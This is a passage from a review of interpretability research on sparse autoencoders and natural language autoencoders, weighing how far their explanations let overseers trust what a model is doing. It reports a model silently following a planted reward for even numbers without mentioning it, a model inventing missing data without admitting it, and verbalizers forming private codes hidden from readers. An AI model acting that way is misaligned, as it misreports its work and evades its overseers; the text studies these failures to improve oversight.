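Chasing a better reconstruction score can also distort the features an SAE learns. Researchers have to decide how many features an SAE may use at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial activations from 50 known features, with 11 active on average, and trained an SAE that could use only five at once. The SAE learned mixtures of the true features and had a mean squared error of 2.73. Under the same limit, a dictionary of the true features had a higher error of 4.88.

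Mixing reduces the error because some features tend to occur together, so a single entry that blends two of them recovers part of both while using only one of the five places. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when the limit is lower than the true number of active features, the correct dictionary does not give the smallest expected error. Training will even move away from the correct dictionary if it starts there. When they set the limit to 11, the SAE learned the true features exactly. So optimizing the score can recover the true features, but only if the researcher chooses the right limit, which nobody knows for a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from how much the dictionary's entries overlap, and think that most SAEs in common use have a limit that is too low.

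*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gets a related result by solving a simplified SAE exactly. Features that share their dimensions with many others come out weaker than they should, and some vanish. If a feature vanishes, an overseer reading a list of active features would see no sign of a concept the model was using.

### A true statement that earns nothing

An NLA is not limited to a fixed dictionary, but its score has its own blind spot. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a short calculation. It assumes, as in the released NLAs, that the activation $h$ and the reconstruction $u$ each have length one. The squared distance between them is then $2 - 2\,h \cdot u$, where $h \cdot u$ is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite.

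A text usually fits more than one activation. The reconstructor sees only the text, so it has to give the same answer for all of them. If $\mu$ is the average of the activations that fit, the expected loss is $2 - 2\,\mu \cdot u$. The best the reconstructor can do is to point $u$ in the direction of $\mu$, which gives

$$\text{best achievable loss} = 2 - 2\lVert\mu\rVert$$

So a text can improve the best achievable loss only by making this average longer.

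Lek and colleagues imagine an activation that is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. With no text, the four directions average to zero and the best loss is 2. If the verbalizer truthfully writes that the activation is horizontal, it rules out half of the possibilities, but right and left still average to zero, so the loss stays at 2. The statement "right or up" also rules out half of the possibilities, but the average of those two directions has a length of about 0.71, so the loss falls to about 0.59. The two statements carry the same amount of information, but only "right or up" improves the score.

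Letting the reconstructor choose the length of its answer would not help, because the best loss would become $1 - \lVert\mu\rVert^2$, which still depends only on the average.

An overseer might well want a statement that does not improve the reconstruction score. Suppose a model represents "this is a test" and "this is real" as opposite directions. The text "the model has made up its mind about whether this is a test" would be true and worth knowing, but both directions fit it, so the average would stay at zero.

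The blind spot is limited because the verbalizer receives the activation and can write "right", which reduces the loss to zero. It matters when the text leaves something unspecified, and at an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, the texts evidently leave quite a lot unspecified. Exact cancellation must be rare in a real model, but a statement that barely changes the average will also improve the score very little.

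Lek and colleagues propose a different reward, Flow-NLA. The reconstructor gets the text and a copy of the activation blurred by random noise, and has to remove the noise. Suppose the true direction is right, but the blurred copy lies about equally close to right and up. The word "horizontal" now helps because it rules out up. Over the whole range of noise levels, it earns about log 2, or 0.69, which is the information gained by halving a set of equally likely options. This repairs the blind spot, but Lek and colleagues acknowledge that Flow-NLA can still reward claims that the source text does not support.

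### Identifying a state and describing it

The objective can fail to reward true statements and to penalize false ones. It scores versions of a claim equally if they lead to the same reconstruction (Dingeto, 2026, *Train the Model, Not the Reader*). Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that, for an overseer, this means a text may contain enough to identify a state without correctly describing what the state does.

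Suppose a text describes an activation as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and claims that it represents the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor can roughly locate the activation from this vocabulary. The claim about softening bad news explains what the activation is for, which is what an overseer wants to know. Šekrst and Geld consider the extreme case in which the vocabulary already gives the reconstructor all it needs. Deleting the claim would then leave the score unchanged. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class might also leave the score unchanged, provided the new words did not change the reconstruction.

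In less extreme cases, the claim about purpose will change the reconstruction somewhat. The claim then raises or lowers the score depending on whether it brings the reconstruction closer to the original activation, and its truth has no direct effect. Šekrst and Geld go further than their argument supports when they conclude that the score is "completely insensitive" to claims about what an activation does. If true descriptions usually bring the reconstruction closer than false ones, they will score better on average, but a good score won't guarantee that any particular description is true.

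Some evidence suggests that this happens for simple claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from NLA texts and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the context worsened it more than deleting unrelated false claims. The pattern was noisy. Šekrst and Geld take it as a sign that the reconstructor responds to closeness, since a false claim on the right subject is closer than one on the wrong subject. They also note that every deleted claim was about the input text, so the test doesn't cover claims about the model's own thinking.

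*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes a similar gap in terms of two games. In training, a speaker sees an activation and sends a message, and a listener tries to rebuild the activation from the message. The score compares the rebuilt activation only with the original. In oversight, the listener has several possible accounts of the same activation and must pick out the true one. NLA training never compares rival accounts, so nothing in it directly teaches the verbalizer to write texts that rule out false ones.

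One of Denamganaï's examples is an explanation that makes nine claims about a conversation, including that the user is asking about trademark compliance. Changing "trademark" to "copyright" makes that claim false but does not affect the other eight. Either version would easily distinguish this conversation from one about cooking or chess, but the difference would matter a great deal to a company's lawyers. Because the wording is almost identical, a reconstructor that responds smoothly to its input will turn both versions into almost the same activation.

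Denamganaï also distinguishes between three kinds of truth. The truth of some claims, such as the one about the trademark, depends on the conversation. The truth of others depends on the activation, and a third group, which includes claims about what the model plans or intends, can be settled only by the whole computation. Overseers can check claims about the conversation by reading it, but they need interpretability tools mainly for claims about plans and intentions.

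Denamganaï states several versions of a conjecture and proves none of them. The weakest is that an NLA could be the best possible by its own objective, and identify every activation perfectly, while being almost useless for telling true accounts from false ones. The two-number example comes close to showing this. If the text has room for only one number, the best choice is the topic, which can separate conversations on different topics but not a correct account of the model's suspicions from an incorrect one. The strongest version is that practically every optimal NLA must fail in this way. Denamganaï calls it "likely false", because accounts that reconstruct well could also happen to be true.

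### What the objective permits

The main reply to these arguments is that the objective permits unfaithful text but does not require it. Describing an activation accurately is one way to help the reconstructor, and may often be the easiest, because the verbalizer and the reconstructor start as copies of the same language model and so share the ordinary meanings of words. The score also penalizes empty text, which a test of truth alone would not. "The model is processing text" is true of every activation, so a reconstructor given only this sentence could do no better than guess the average activation.

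Overseers can also check the text without relying on the score, by changing the model's state and seeing what happens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's text suggested that the model was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The team changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the text, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the outputs to the model's own activation. If the text had been wrong about the plan, there would have been little reason for this to change the rhyme. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended on "mouse" or "house", though the attempt succeeded only about half the time.

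The word "mouse" was in the edited text, so the push might have just made the model more likely to write it. A further experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The team then replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the NLA's text, and the resulting push made the model give odd numbers much more often. That was the only change, so the edit could not have worked by promoting a particular number.

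Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited state influenced the model's choice. But they doubt that the experiment shows a "belief" about rewards, since a representation of the instructions might respond in the same way. They suggest making the procedure a routine check, in which an overseer edits a claim about what a state does and sees whether the reconstruction moves. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the claim, and the overseer should mark the claim as unverified. If it does, the overseer can push the model in that direction and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

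This seems a sensible minimum for any claim in a safety report. It works best when the overseer knows what behaviour to expect, as with a rhyme or an odd number. It is harder to apply to a hidden aim that might affect behaviour only in rare circumstances.

We can't tell from these arguments how often a readable summary of a real model misleads its readers. That depends on how much variance the safety-relevant directions carry, how often the states that fit a text cancel out, and how closely true wording goes with good reconstruction, which may all differ between models. Lek and colleagues leave open whether better reconstruction necessarily increases confabulation. To find out how common these failures are, researchers have to count errors in actual explanations, using cases where they already know the right answer.

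## Controlled tests of explanations written in words

Most experiments so far have checked claims about the model's input text, because researchers can compare these claims with the text itself. A verbalizer could get many of them right without revealing anything about the model.

### Whose knowledge is it?

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) defines privileged information as information that someone can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. The paper tests whether two methods older than NLAs convey it. Patchscopes inserts one activation into a model with no special training, which then completes a prompt about that activation. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about activations, much as an activation oracle does.

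The team took its questions from earlier papers that had used them to evaluate verbalizers. Examples include which currency a country uses, which sport an athlete plays, and which constellation a star belongs to. The verbalizer received the question and the target model's activations. For comparison, the team gave an ordinary copy of the same model the question and the original text, but no activations.

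On Llama 3, an open model from Meta, the LIT verbalizer answered 64 percent of the questions correctly on average, as did the copy that had only the text. On Ministral, an open model from the French company Mistral, the verbalizer scored 61 percent and the text-only copy scored 68 percent. Patchscopes did much worse on both models. A good score on these questions therefore does not show that a verbalizer has extracted any information from the target model beyond the text that model was given.

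A further experiment showed that a verbalizer could get such a score by recovering the input text and then answering from its own general knowledge. The team trained a separate model to reconstruct the original text from a layer of activations, then had an ordinary Llama 3 answer the questions from the reconstructed text. This two-step method was about as accurate as LIT.

To separate the information in the target model from the information in the verbalizer, Li and colleagues invented people, each with a home country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They trained only the target model on biographies of these people. When the attributes fitted the names, so that a reader could guess a person's country from the name, LIT got the country right 72 percent of the time. When the team shuffled the attributes, its accuracy fell to 3 percent, and the verbalizer's answers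 matched the stereotypes better than they matched what the target had learned. With made-up names and made-up attributes, both methods scored zero on every question.

Another possible explanation for the zero is that the answers were hard to find in the target's activations. The target had learned the facts, but in a later version with at most ten possible answers per question, even a probe trained on its activations was right only 18 to 38 percent of the time.

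In the reverse experiment, which is harder to explain away, the team taught the invented facts to the verbalizer but not to the target. A faithful verbalizer should then have had nothing to report, but LIT gave the "right" answer 12 to 45 percent of the time, depending on the question, and Patchscopes 24 to 50 percent. Some of these answers were presumably lucky guesses, but luck alone probably doesn't explain the higher figures. If an overseer wants to find out whether a model knows how to do something dangerous, a verbalizer that knows how may describe its own knowledge instead.

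Li and colleagues used fairly small models, with about eight billion parameters, and did not test NLAs. An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the target, so the two begin with the same knowledge, but this makes it harder to tell whether a description contains the target's knowledge or the verbalizer's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all their tests of NLA explanations. They use these tests only to compare one NLA with another.

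They also point out that asking a verbalizer a question gives it something to confabulate around. When they trained activation oracles, simple rewording shifted the scores by about 10 percent in either direction. In one case, the target model had responded to a request about bypassing electronic locks, and the oracle explained the model's behaviour with an invented story about memorable brand names. An NLA gets no question, so if it mentions a subject, this is somewhat better evidence that the subject was in the activation.

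There is also some direct evidence that NLAs can convey privileged information. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a piece of prose written between 1700 and 1920, or the native language of someone writing in English. They removed documents that gave the answer away and worded each question in 32 ways. For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when given an NLA's descriptions of its activations than when given the document itself. The descriptions evidently contained information that Qwen had extracted from the document but could not give in its answers. However, Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the document alone, so an overseer with access to such a model would have little need for the NLA on these questions.

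### Where the categories come from

The foresters chose the sizes that their coloured nails stood for. An NLA's categories come largely from the prompt its developers write for the warm start, when the verbalizer learns to imitate another model's summaries.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features of each unfinished passage that would matter most to a language model predicting the next words. They suggested looking for features such as grammar, genre, tone and the direction of an argument, and required the last feature to describe the very end of the passage. One passage, about a political purge in Korea in 1519, stopped in the middle of the word "Joseon". Claude wrote that the dynasty's name needed completing, that the story was moving on to a cabinet meeting, and that the style was that of a formal chronicle. The reconstructor was also trained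 on these lists before the main training.

Claude never saw an activation, so its lists are guesses based on the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and inevitably introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. They used the warm start because some early runs without it had ended in garbled text. The finished NLAs still produce text in the style of Claude's summaries.

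Lek and colleagues cite an experiment that tested how much the guesses matter. The researchers trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with the published method, changing only what Claude wrote for the warm start. In one version, they added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every guess. The verbalizer learned to repeat the sentence, but it had disappeared from every explanation before the main training was an eighth complete. In another version, Claude wove a love of Carthage into the guesses. This was almost as easy to remove, and after 200 of the 780 rounds of training, only 0.6 percent of explanations mentioned Carthage.

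An explanation has limited space, so training removes words that do not help the reconstructor. It did much less to remove false statements. In a third version, the researchers told Claude to make every statement false. The resulting NLA started the main training with an FVE of 0.33, against 0.61 for a normal one, but finished at 0.68 against 0.70. Yet when Claude Opus 4.8 checked the claims in its explanations of 1,000 new texts, 99.3 percent were judged implausible. The normal NLA had a higher share of plausible claims, but that share fell from 21 percent after the warm start to 7.6 percent after the main training.

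Nearly worthless text could support such a good reconstruction in at least two ways. Even when Claude was trying to write falsehoods, it almost always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and that word may account for much of the score. The researchers trained another NLA only on the part of Claude's guess that dealt with the end of the passage, and it reached 0.67. Claude's falsehoods may also have varied with the passage in a regular way, so that the reconstructor could learn what each kind indicated.

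The experiment used one small model and little training data, and the NLAs for Claude are much more accurate. But it shows that an overseer can't detect a bad warm start from the FVE, since two NLAs with almost the same FVE differed tenfold in how often their claims were plausible.

### How many claims hold up

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied confabulation in the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. They ran it on ordinary text and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract the checkable claims and compare them with the text. More specific claims were much less likely to be accurate. About 64 percent of claims about a text's theme matched the text, compared with 28 percent of claims naming a person, place or work and 24 percent of claims about finer details.

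Most of the false claims were related to the subject. For a text about Korean historical records, for instance, the NLA's explanation included the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real set of royal annals that the text did not mention. An overseer could correctly infer the general subject from this explanation but would be wrong to report that the text mentioned the annals.

The team also looked at the explanations for the last ten tokens of each text. Claims that recurred from one token to the next were more likely to be true, so the team gives them more weight when it audits a model. This seems sensible, but repetition isn't independent confirmation, because the same verbalizer produced all ten explanations and could repeat the same mistake.

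Lek and colleagues measured how useful an explanation is separately from how accurate it is. To test usefulness, they gave a language model an explanation without the text it was about, then asked multiple-choice questions about that text, such as its topic, its tense, or whether it contained a certain name. They also asked the model to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates. To test accuracy, they split the explanation into single claims and failed any claim that the text contradicted or did not support. The table gives the results for the four NLAs that Anthropic has released for open models.

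| Target model | Claims that failed | Share of the explanation they took up | Questions answered correctly | Continuations picked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

At least three quarters of the claims failed for every model, yet a reader with only the explanation could answer about 80 percent or more of the questions. In one example, the source text says that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gives three wrong real names, Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell, but a reader can still tell that the passage is about someone's real name.

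The explanations convey more than the general subject. Lek and colleagues paired texts that were nearly alike but had different answers to the same question. One such pair would be "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", if the question was who lent the book. For each text, they compared the probability the reader assigned to the right answer when given that text's explanation and when given the other text's explanation. After the warm start, the right answer was typically two to three times as probable with the right explanation as with the other explanation. A few hundred rounds of training raised this to between three and eleven times.

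The failure rates also need careful reading, because a claim counts as supported only if the text states or implies it, whether or not it is true of the model. The NLA's suggestion about Claude's Russian replies, for example, would have failed the test, although it was exactly what the audit team needed to know. The test therefore counts some privileged information as confabulation. This is unlikely to explain most of the failures, since many are plainly invented names and quotations.

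The studies reached different results on whether training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as their Claude NLAs improved. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models and found that an index of unsupported claims and bad writing rose with the FVE, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. The two teams used different models and judges, so each result may be correct for its own setup. But neither team found that false claims became less frequent as reconstruction improved.

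Flow-NLA, the alternative reward that Lek and colleagues propose, reduced the share of claims that failed from 77.8 to 60.8 percent on Gemma-3-12B and by about 8 to 12 percentage points on the other two models, but most claims still failed. The explanations stayed about as useful for answering questions.

### Which claims the reconstruction uses

Dingeto had a language model change one claim in an explanation and leave the rest alone. The reconstructor was then run on both versions. If the reconstruction got noticeably worse, it had depended on that claim. Of 1,517 claims from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, the reconstruction depended on only about 2 percent. The figure was 4.2 percent with the most generous threshold and 1.6 percent with the strictest.

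These figures are lower bounds because the test misses a good deal. When the activation was known to contain a topic, the method recovered that topic only 28 percent of the time. The result also varies with how carefully the edits are made. An earlier editing model often rewrote the surrounding words too, which made the reconstruction appear to depend on about seven times as many claims.

Still, the reconstruction seems to rely mainly on the gist. Explanations kept 89 percent of their score when Dingeto had them paraphrased, but only 4 percent when the content words were blanked out. Many of the details may not have been in the activation, since probes recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as the general subject. If so, the verbalizer has no way to get those details right, and an honest explanation would leave them out.

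The reconstruction can also depend on a false claim. Dingeto studied this with small models trained on stories built from a template, so that each claim could be judged true or false with certainty. Each story had a name, a place and an object, followed by an activity and an ending. The NLA had to describe an activation taken after the object but before the activity.

In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The NLA described Mia at a market carrying a mirror, yet the reconstruction was excellent. Replacing "market" or "mirror" with another word made it worse, while replacing "Mia", the only correct detail of the three, made almost no difference. The verbalizer and the reconstructor were apparently using "market" and "mirror" as signals for something else. Dingeto calls this a private code and found one in all five runs of the standard training.

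A test with a second reconstructor, which had never seen this NLA's explanations, confirmed that the code was private. With the original reconstructor, 53 to 89 percent of the coded claims affected the reconstruction. With the new one, only 8 to 23 percent did, while true claims still affected it. Like the new reconstructor, a human overseer has not learned the code, but the overseer would also believe the claim about the market.

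Researchers have looked for hidden codes in the full-sized NLAs and found little. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. This drop did not grow during training. Denamganaï had an outside model reword explanations from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The typical rewording moved the reconstruction only 2.1 percent of the way towards the reconstruction for a different conversation. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2 percent, so the NLA may have some conventions about word order. About one rewording in twenty damaged the reconstruction much more than the typical one, and these could not be identified from their wording.

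These results make it unlikely that the released NLAs hide much information in their choice of synonyms or punctuation. They are weaker evidence against codes like the one in the story. A paraphrase or French translation of "Mia was at the market" still says that Mia was at the market. If a reconstructor has learned that markets stand for forests, it may decode either version as well as the original. A better test is to give the explanation to a reader that was not trained with the verbalizer. Lek and colleagues did this with their multiple-choice questions, and the good results suggest that much of the useful information is in ordinary English. They don't rule out that the reconstructor also uses some of the false details.

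### Telling a true account from a near miss

An overseer often has to choose between two accounts that differ in one important respect. Denamganaï tested whether an NLA helps with this choice, using 40 real conversations and the NLA's own reconstructor as a stand-in for the overseer. The reconstructor turned each candidate account into an activation, and the account whose activation was closest to the real one was selected. This setup favors the NLA, because a human overseer did not train with the verbalizer and cannot compare an account with the real activation.

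The correct account won all 320 comparisons against accounts of other conversations. Against a version with one claim changed, such as "copyright" for "trademark", it won only 60.2 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. This figure comes from 35 conversations and has a 95 percent confidence interval of 47 to 73 percent, so it may be no better than guessing. Versions with two or four changed claims were about as hard to reject.

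This is because changing one claim in an account increased the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation by only 0.06 degrees on average, while substituting the account of another conversation increased it by almost 24 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim the same increased it by 1.78 degrees, so harmless rewording added far more error than a false statement did.

The experiment probably makes the NLA look worse than it is. Denamganaï had to assume that the NLA's original explanation was true and the edited version false. But Lek and colleagues found that more than nine tenths of the claims made by the released NLA for this model had no support in the text. Many of the edits may therefore have replaced one false claim with another, and in those cases there was no particular reason to expect the original to do better. A fairer experiment would start from explanations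 that someone had checked against the conversation.

Even so, the perfect score against other conversations is a poor measure of what an overseer can conclude from the explanation. It shows that the explanation belongs to the right conversation, but an overseer who has the transcript already knows which conversation that is.

### Training for accuracy

If training for reconstruction does not reward accurate explanations, developers can add a separate reward for accuracy. Bazzani and Mossing took NLAs that had finished 500 rounds of training and trained them for 50 more with such a reward. Claude Opus 4.8 scored each explanation's accuracy from 1 to 9 by comparing it with the text and with four continuations that the target model might have written. The extra training substantially raised the share of correct claims about the text. The only clear loss was that the NLAs got worse at mentioning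 a concept that the researchers had added to the activations.

Applying the same kind of extra reward throughout training worked badly, because the NLAs made fewer false claims mainly by saying less. One text came from a Korean language programme offering Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA placed the event at both Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the extra reward throughout described an academic event, "likely university setting", connected with Korean language or culture. That description is less likely to be false, but it is of little use to an overseer. Bazzani and Mossing therefore applied the extra reward only in a short final stage, which made the text only slightly vaguer.

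The extra reward is also limited because the judge was told neither to reward nor to penalize claims it could not check, including those about the model's inner state. The verbalizer thus learned to be accurate about the text, but nobody knows whether this accuracy extends to its claims about the model's thinking. The reward could even make errors in those claims harder to notice, since an overseer who finds that every checkable claim is true will trust the others more. Lek and colleagues raise a different worry, that supervision based on the text would push explanations away from information found only in the activations.

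Training for longer doesn't solve the problem either. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, every test score rose steeply during the first 100 rounds. After that, the NLAs got worse at identifying the period of a piece of prose and at naming a plausible method behind an answer to a maths problem, even though the reconstruction kept improving. Training may have replaced details useful to an auditor with details more useful to the reconstructor.

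### Claims about the model's own reasoning

Almost all of these error rates are for claims about the input text. The rate for claims about plans and motives might be higher or lower. A verbalizer that invents quotations may well invent motives too, but a plan that affects everything a model writes might be easier to read from an activation than a name that appeared once in the input.

To test such claims, researchers need cases where they can be fairly sure what is going on inside the model. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases in which it reliably made up the missing information without admitting it. Some NLA explanations of the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records". A judge flagged only about 1 percent of explanations in cases where Qwen had made nothing up, which suggests the NLA was detecting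 something real. But "mock" could also refer to the artificial set-up, and the results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use the test to compare NLAs.

In their other test, Bazzani and Mossing checked whether an NLA's explanation could show why a model had made a mistake. They gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, and then one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen chose the wrong option, they asked the question again without the mark. The mark had misled Qwen if it now answered correctly, but not if it made the same mistake. A judge then tried to tell the two cases apart using the NLA's explanation of the activation at the mark. Performance improved early in training and then levelled off, and none of the changes to the NLA helped much. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that an activation may contain little information about what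 the model would have done in other circumstances. If so, a better verbalizer could not supply that information, and an overseer who wants to know why a model answered as it did would have to run this kind of comparison.

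## Controlled tests of feature labels and circuit diagrams

A person or another model labels a sparse autoencoder's features after training. The autoencoder itself produces no text, so it cannot make up a quotation or a motive, but errors can enter during either training or labeling.

### From a dictionary to a label

One feature from Gemma-2-9B, another of Google's open models, shows how this happens. Google trained a dictionary of about 131,000 features on one layer of the model, of which about 114 are active at a typical token. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, searched the dictionary for features that indicated whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room".

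The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct can contain important information. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained one probe for harmful requests on Gemma's activations and another on an SAE's reconstructions of them. They compared the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC of the probe trained on reconstructions was 0.002 lower on requests like those used in training and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar kinds. The information lost in reconstruction therefore mattered mainly for unfamiliar requests, which are the hardest for an overseer to prepare for.

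The next step is to read the texts that activate the feature most. Kantamneni and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet do this, and it labeled their feature "mentions of living rooms". Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues use a typical version of the procedure in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They show a language model up to 15 of the top texts and ask for a short description. Reading only the top texts leaves out weak activations. Smith and colleagues say small activations often don't seem interpretable, and they add some weaker examples when they generate labels.

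The top examples can also mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the same part of a language model seemed to stand for different concepts depending on which dataset the top texts came from.

The label "mentions of living rooms" was correct for English, where the feature alone identified the phrase with an AUC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages. The feature was more active on the English than on any of the translations, and it was not active on the French at all. An overseer who trusted the label might conclude from an inactive feature that a French conversation had nothing to do with living rooms, a mistake that would be serious if the label were "requests for weapons".

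Some labels are plainly wrong. Another feature in the dictionary picked out Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

Korznikov and colleagues score a feature's label by giving it to a second model with 100 texts, half of which activate the feature, and asking the model which ones do. The score is the share it gets right. But the other 50 texts are random, so they are unlikely to include a French description of a living room. The label "mentions of living rooms" would therefore probably score very well even if the feature responded only to English.

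Averaging scores over a whole dictionary can also hide problems. Smith and colleagues imagine an SAE in which almost every feature responds to one particular pair of words, while a few incomprehensible features do most of the reconstruction. The average label score would be extremely high, even though the incomprehensible features would be active on nearly every text. Smith and colleagues recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often.

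Even a perfect score would show only that the label predicts when a feature is active, not what the feature does to the model's output. Šekrst and Geld note that the OpenAI researchers who first automated labelling, in 2023, acknowledged this limit. A label may describe something that only tends to occur alongside the feature's real function, and it may then fail on new data. To test whether a label describes a feature's effects, researchers would have to change the feature's strength and see whether someone who had read only the label could predict the change in output.

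### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that highlight the important parts of an image. Some produced much the same picture after the team replaced the network's parameters with random ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to SAEs.

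They used Pythia, a family of open language models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In each model they replaced the parameters with random numbers that had the same average and spread, then trained SAEs on the resulting activations. As a control that ought to fail, they gave a normally trained model fresh random noise in place of every token, so that a word never had the same representation twice. For each SAE, a Llama model labelled 100 features and then used the labels to judge which words in further examples had activated those features.

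The labels for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained ones, while the control scored near chance. A readable dictionary with high-scoring labels is therefore poor evidence that the network has learned the concepts the labels describe.

This is probably because text already has a lot of structure. A random network transforms a given word in much the same way each time, so an SAE can still learn a feature for that word. One feature from an untrained Pythia model responded to "trainers" whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes, so its activity is easy to predict. But it tracks the string of letters rather than any of the three meanings.

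Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they counted how many distinct tokens each feature responded to. In the later layers of trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while features from random models mostly responded to only one or a few. Some features from trained models covered many tokens and still had labels that predicted them well. The dictionaries for trained models evidently contain something extra that the average label score does not reflect.

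Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. They set the SAEs' limit on active features correctly, avoiding the error to which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had traced the failures in their own artificial data. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four SAE designs each explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features and the fourth recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common, so an overseer looking for a rare behaviour could miss it.

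They then trained SAEs on activations from a real model, Gemma-2-2B, but kept part of each SAE random. In one version, the feature directions were random and could not change. In another, they started random and could move only a limited distance. A third version fixed the part of the SAE that determines which texts activate a feature. The table gives the scores that Korznikov and colleagues highlight.

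| Test | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Labels predict which texts activate a feature | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| A single feature identifies a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| An edit changes one fact and leaves others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test does concern effects. For example, the researchers replace some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still says that people in Paris speak French. But a training procedure chooses which features to replace, without using the labels, so this experiment doesn't show whether a person could have predicted the edit from the labels either.

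These results are less damning than they look, because the version that came closest to full training could still turn each direction by up to about 37 degrees from its random start. That is a lot of room in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the rest of the SAE trained normally. Training the directions clearly achieves something, since the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to around 0.6 when the directions could not move at all.

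However, it hardly affects scores on the concept test. In one setting, the best single feature identified concepts with an accuracy of 0.70 both with completely random directions and after full training. Among almost 74,000 features, one will probably match a simple concept by luck. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs, which seems right. An overseer who hears that a dictionary has passed the standard tests should ask how a partly random one would have done.

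### Features against simple probes

Even if nobody can check a dictionary against the model's true concepts, researchers can test whether it helps with a practical task. Smith and colleagues chose the task of detecting harmful requests. They disguised some of these requests with jailbreaks, wordings meant to get round a model's safeguards. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. They trained the probes on one set of jailbreaks and tested them on different ones.

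The team expected SAE features to do well on the new jailbreaks, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data. But an ordinary linear probe on the raw activations scored above 0.999 on the new requests, and the best single feature generally did much worse. A combination of about 20 features could fit the training data, but it also lost accuracy on the new requests. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Partly because of these results, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

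Kantamneni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using 113 datasets, on subjects from grammar to New York boroughs. They imagined a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on a validation set. Adding SAE probes to those methods did not improve results on average, even when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. SAE probes also did no better than an ordinary probe when some of the training answers were wrong.

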